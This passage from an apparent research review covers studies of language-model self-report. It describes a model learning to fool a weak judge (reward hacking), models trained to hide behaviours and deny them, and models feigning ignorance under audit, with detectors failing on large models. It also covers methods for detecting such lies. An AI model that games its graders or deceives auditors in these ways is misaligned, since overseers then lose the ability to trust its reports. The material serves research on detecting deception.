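OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge that it could fool. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, which a better judge rated as less accurate. Its confessions became more accurate, and towards the end of training it admitted nearly all its violations. This is encouraging, because the judge's weakness corrupted the answers without corrupting the confessions. But admitting a violation was also an easy way to score well, so a model that merely predicted the judge's scores would have confessed too. A test that distinguishes honest confession from predicting the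 judge would need a judge that scores a particular false confession above the true one.

A model can also confess to a behaviour it does not have. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) looked for confessions to 14 hidden behaviours and found that the rates varied greatly with the behaviour and the wording of the question. A control model, trained on the output of a teacher without a hidden behaviour, also gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession. It matched no implanted behaviour, and its details largely followed from the question. A model rewarded for admissions could learn to make the admissions the questioner seems to expect.

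### Reports of learned preferences

Some researchers give a model preferences that nobody could guess and then ask it to describe them, which tests self-report more broadly while keeping an exact answer key. *Can LLMs Introspect?*, a 2026 review of evidence for introspection, describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues in which models learned to make choices according to random weights, such as how much one product feature counts against another. The weights the models reported correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. After further training on accurate reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 in subjects the report training hadn't covered.

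The training also made the models' reports of their existing preferences more accurate, in subjects absent from all the fine-tuning. Those correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. Models without the fine-tuning could not guess the random weights, so common sense can't explain the reports on them. But, as *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes, fine-tuning might have given the models stored facts about their preferences. They could then repeat those facts without using the process that makes the choice, much as a person can know that they are impatient without noticing it at the time.

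Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for that difference in the computation. They trained models to make decisions for invented characters with hidden preferences, but never to report anything. With enough training, accurate reports could emerge anyway. As they did, the representation of the preferences moved to earlier layers, where the parts of the model that produce words could presumably use it.

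Atkinson and colleagues also found that models that reported faithfully used more similar parts of their computation to decide and to report than unfaithful models did. A measure like this could be valuable where no answer key exists, because it doesn't require knowing the right report. A comparable test for confidence would measure whether the computation behind a stated 60% overlaps with the computation behind the answer. The study used a controlled setting with known preferences, so it is not yet known whether the measure works for reports of uncertainty.

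*Introspection Adapters* (2026) trained an add-on that makes fine-tuned models describe behaviours they have learned. The add-on also generalized to kinds of behaviour it was not trained on. The paper leaves open whether this is introspection in the strict sense.

### False claims of ignorance

Models can be trained to conceal what they know. For *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers trained 13 versions of two Qwen models with hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring the model over its competitors. Each version reasoned openly about its behaviour before answering, but denied it when a user asked. The denials show that a model can give a false self-report even when it knows the truth, though the researchers had trained these models to lie.

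In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) studied models that feign ignorance of harmful topics when audited, and trained classifiers to detect the concealment. On smaller models the classifiers were more reliable than human evaluators, but they did not transfer reliably to new kinds of model or new topics. On models with more than 70 billion parameters, the classifiers did no better than chance. An auditor who sees only a large model's replies may therefore be unable to tell a sincere "I don't know" from a false one.

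A model's answer probabilities may still reveal that it is lying. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested eight models that deny having a hidden goal. After each denial, the researchers asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer instead of relying on its written reply. This score separated lies from honest answers with a median AUROC of 0.91, about as well as methods that read the activations. As in the calibration experiments, the models' written answers left out information that their computation contained. This is evidence about self-report, and the models had not been trained against this particular test.

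Censorship in Chinese models provides a test case that researchers did not have to construct. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied models whose developers trained them to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts. When asked about the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, Qwen3 usually gives false answers but occasionally gives true ones, so it has at least some of the knowledge. The test covers factual statements, but it involves knowledge the model was trained to suppress rather than uncertainty.

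The researchers fine-tuned the models on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, including confessions of earlier deception. This was among the methods that most reliably increased truthful answers on 90 censored questions, so honesty training did carry over to subjects on which the developers' training had discouraged honesty. When asked to classify its own replies as true or false, a censored model did nearly as well as an uncensored model, so it could often recognize falsehoods that it had just written.

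No method removed all the false answers, however. Casademunt and colleagues also preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over those they always refused, so their results are weaker evidence about knowledge that a model never reveals. If a model only ever says "I don't know", an auditor has no occasional true answer to indicate that it is hiding something.
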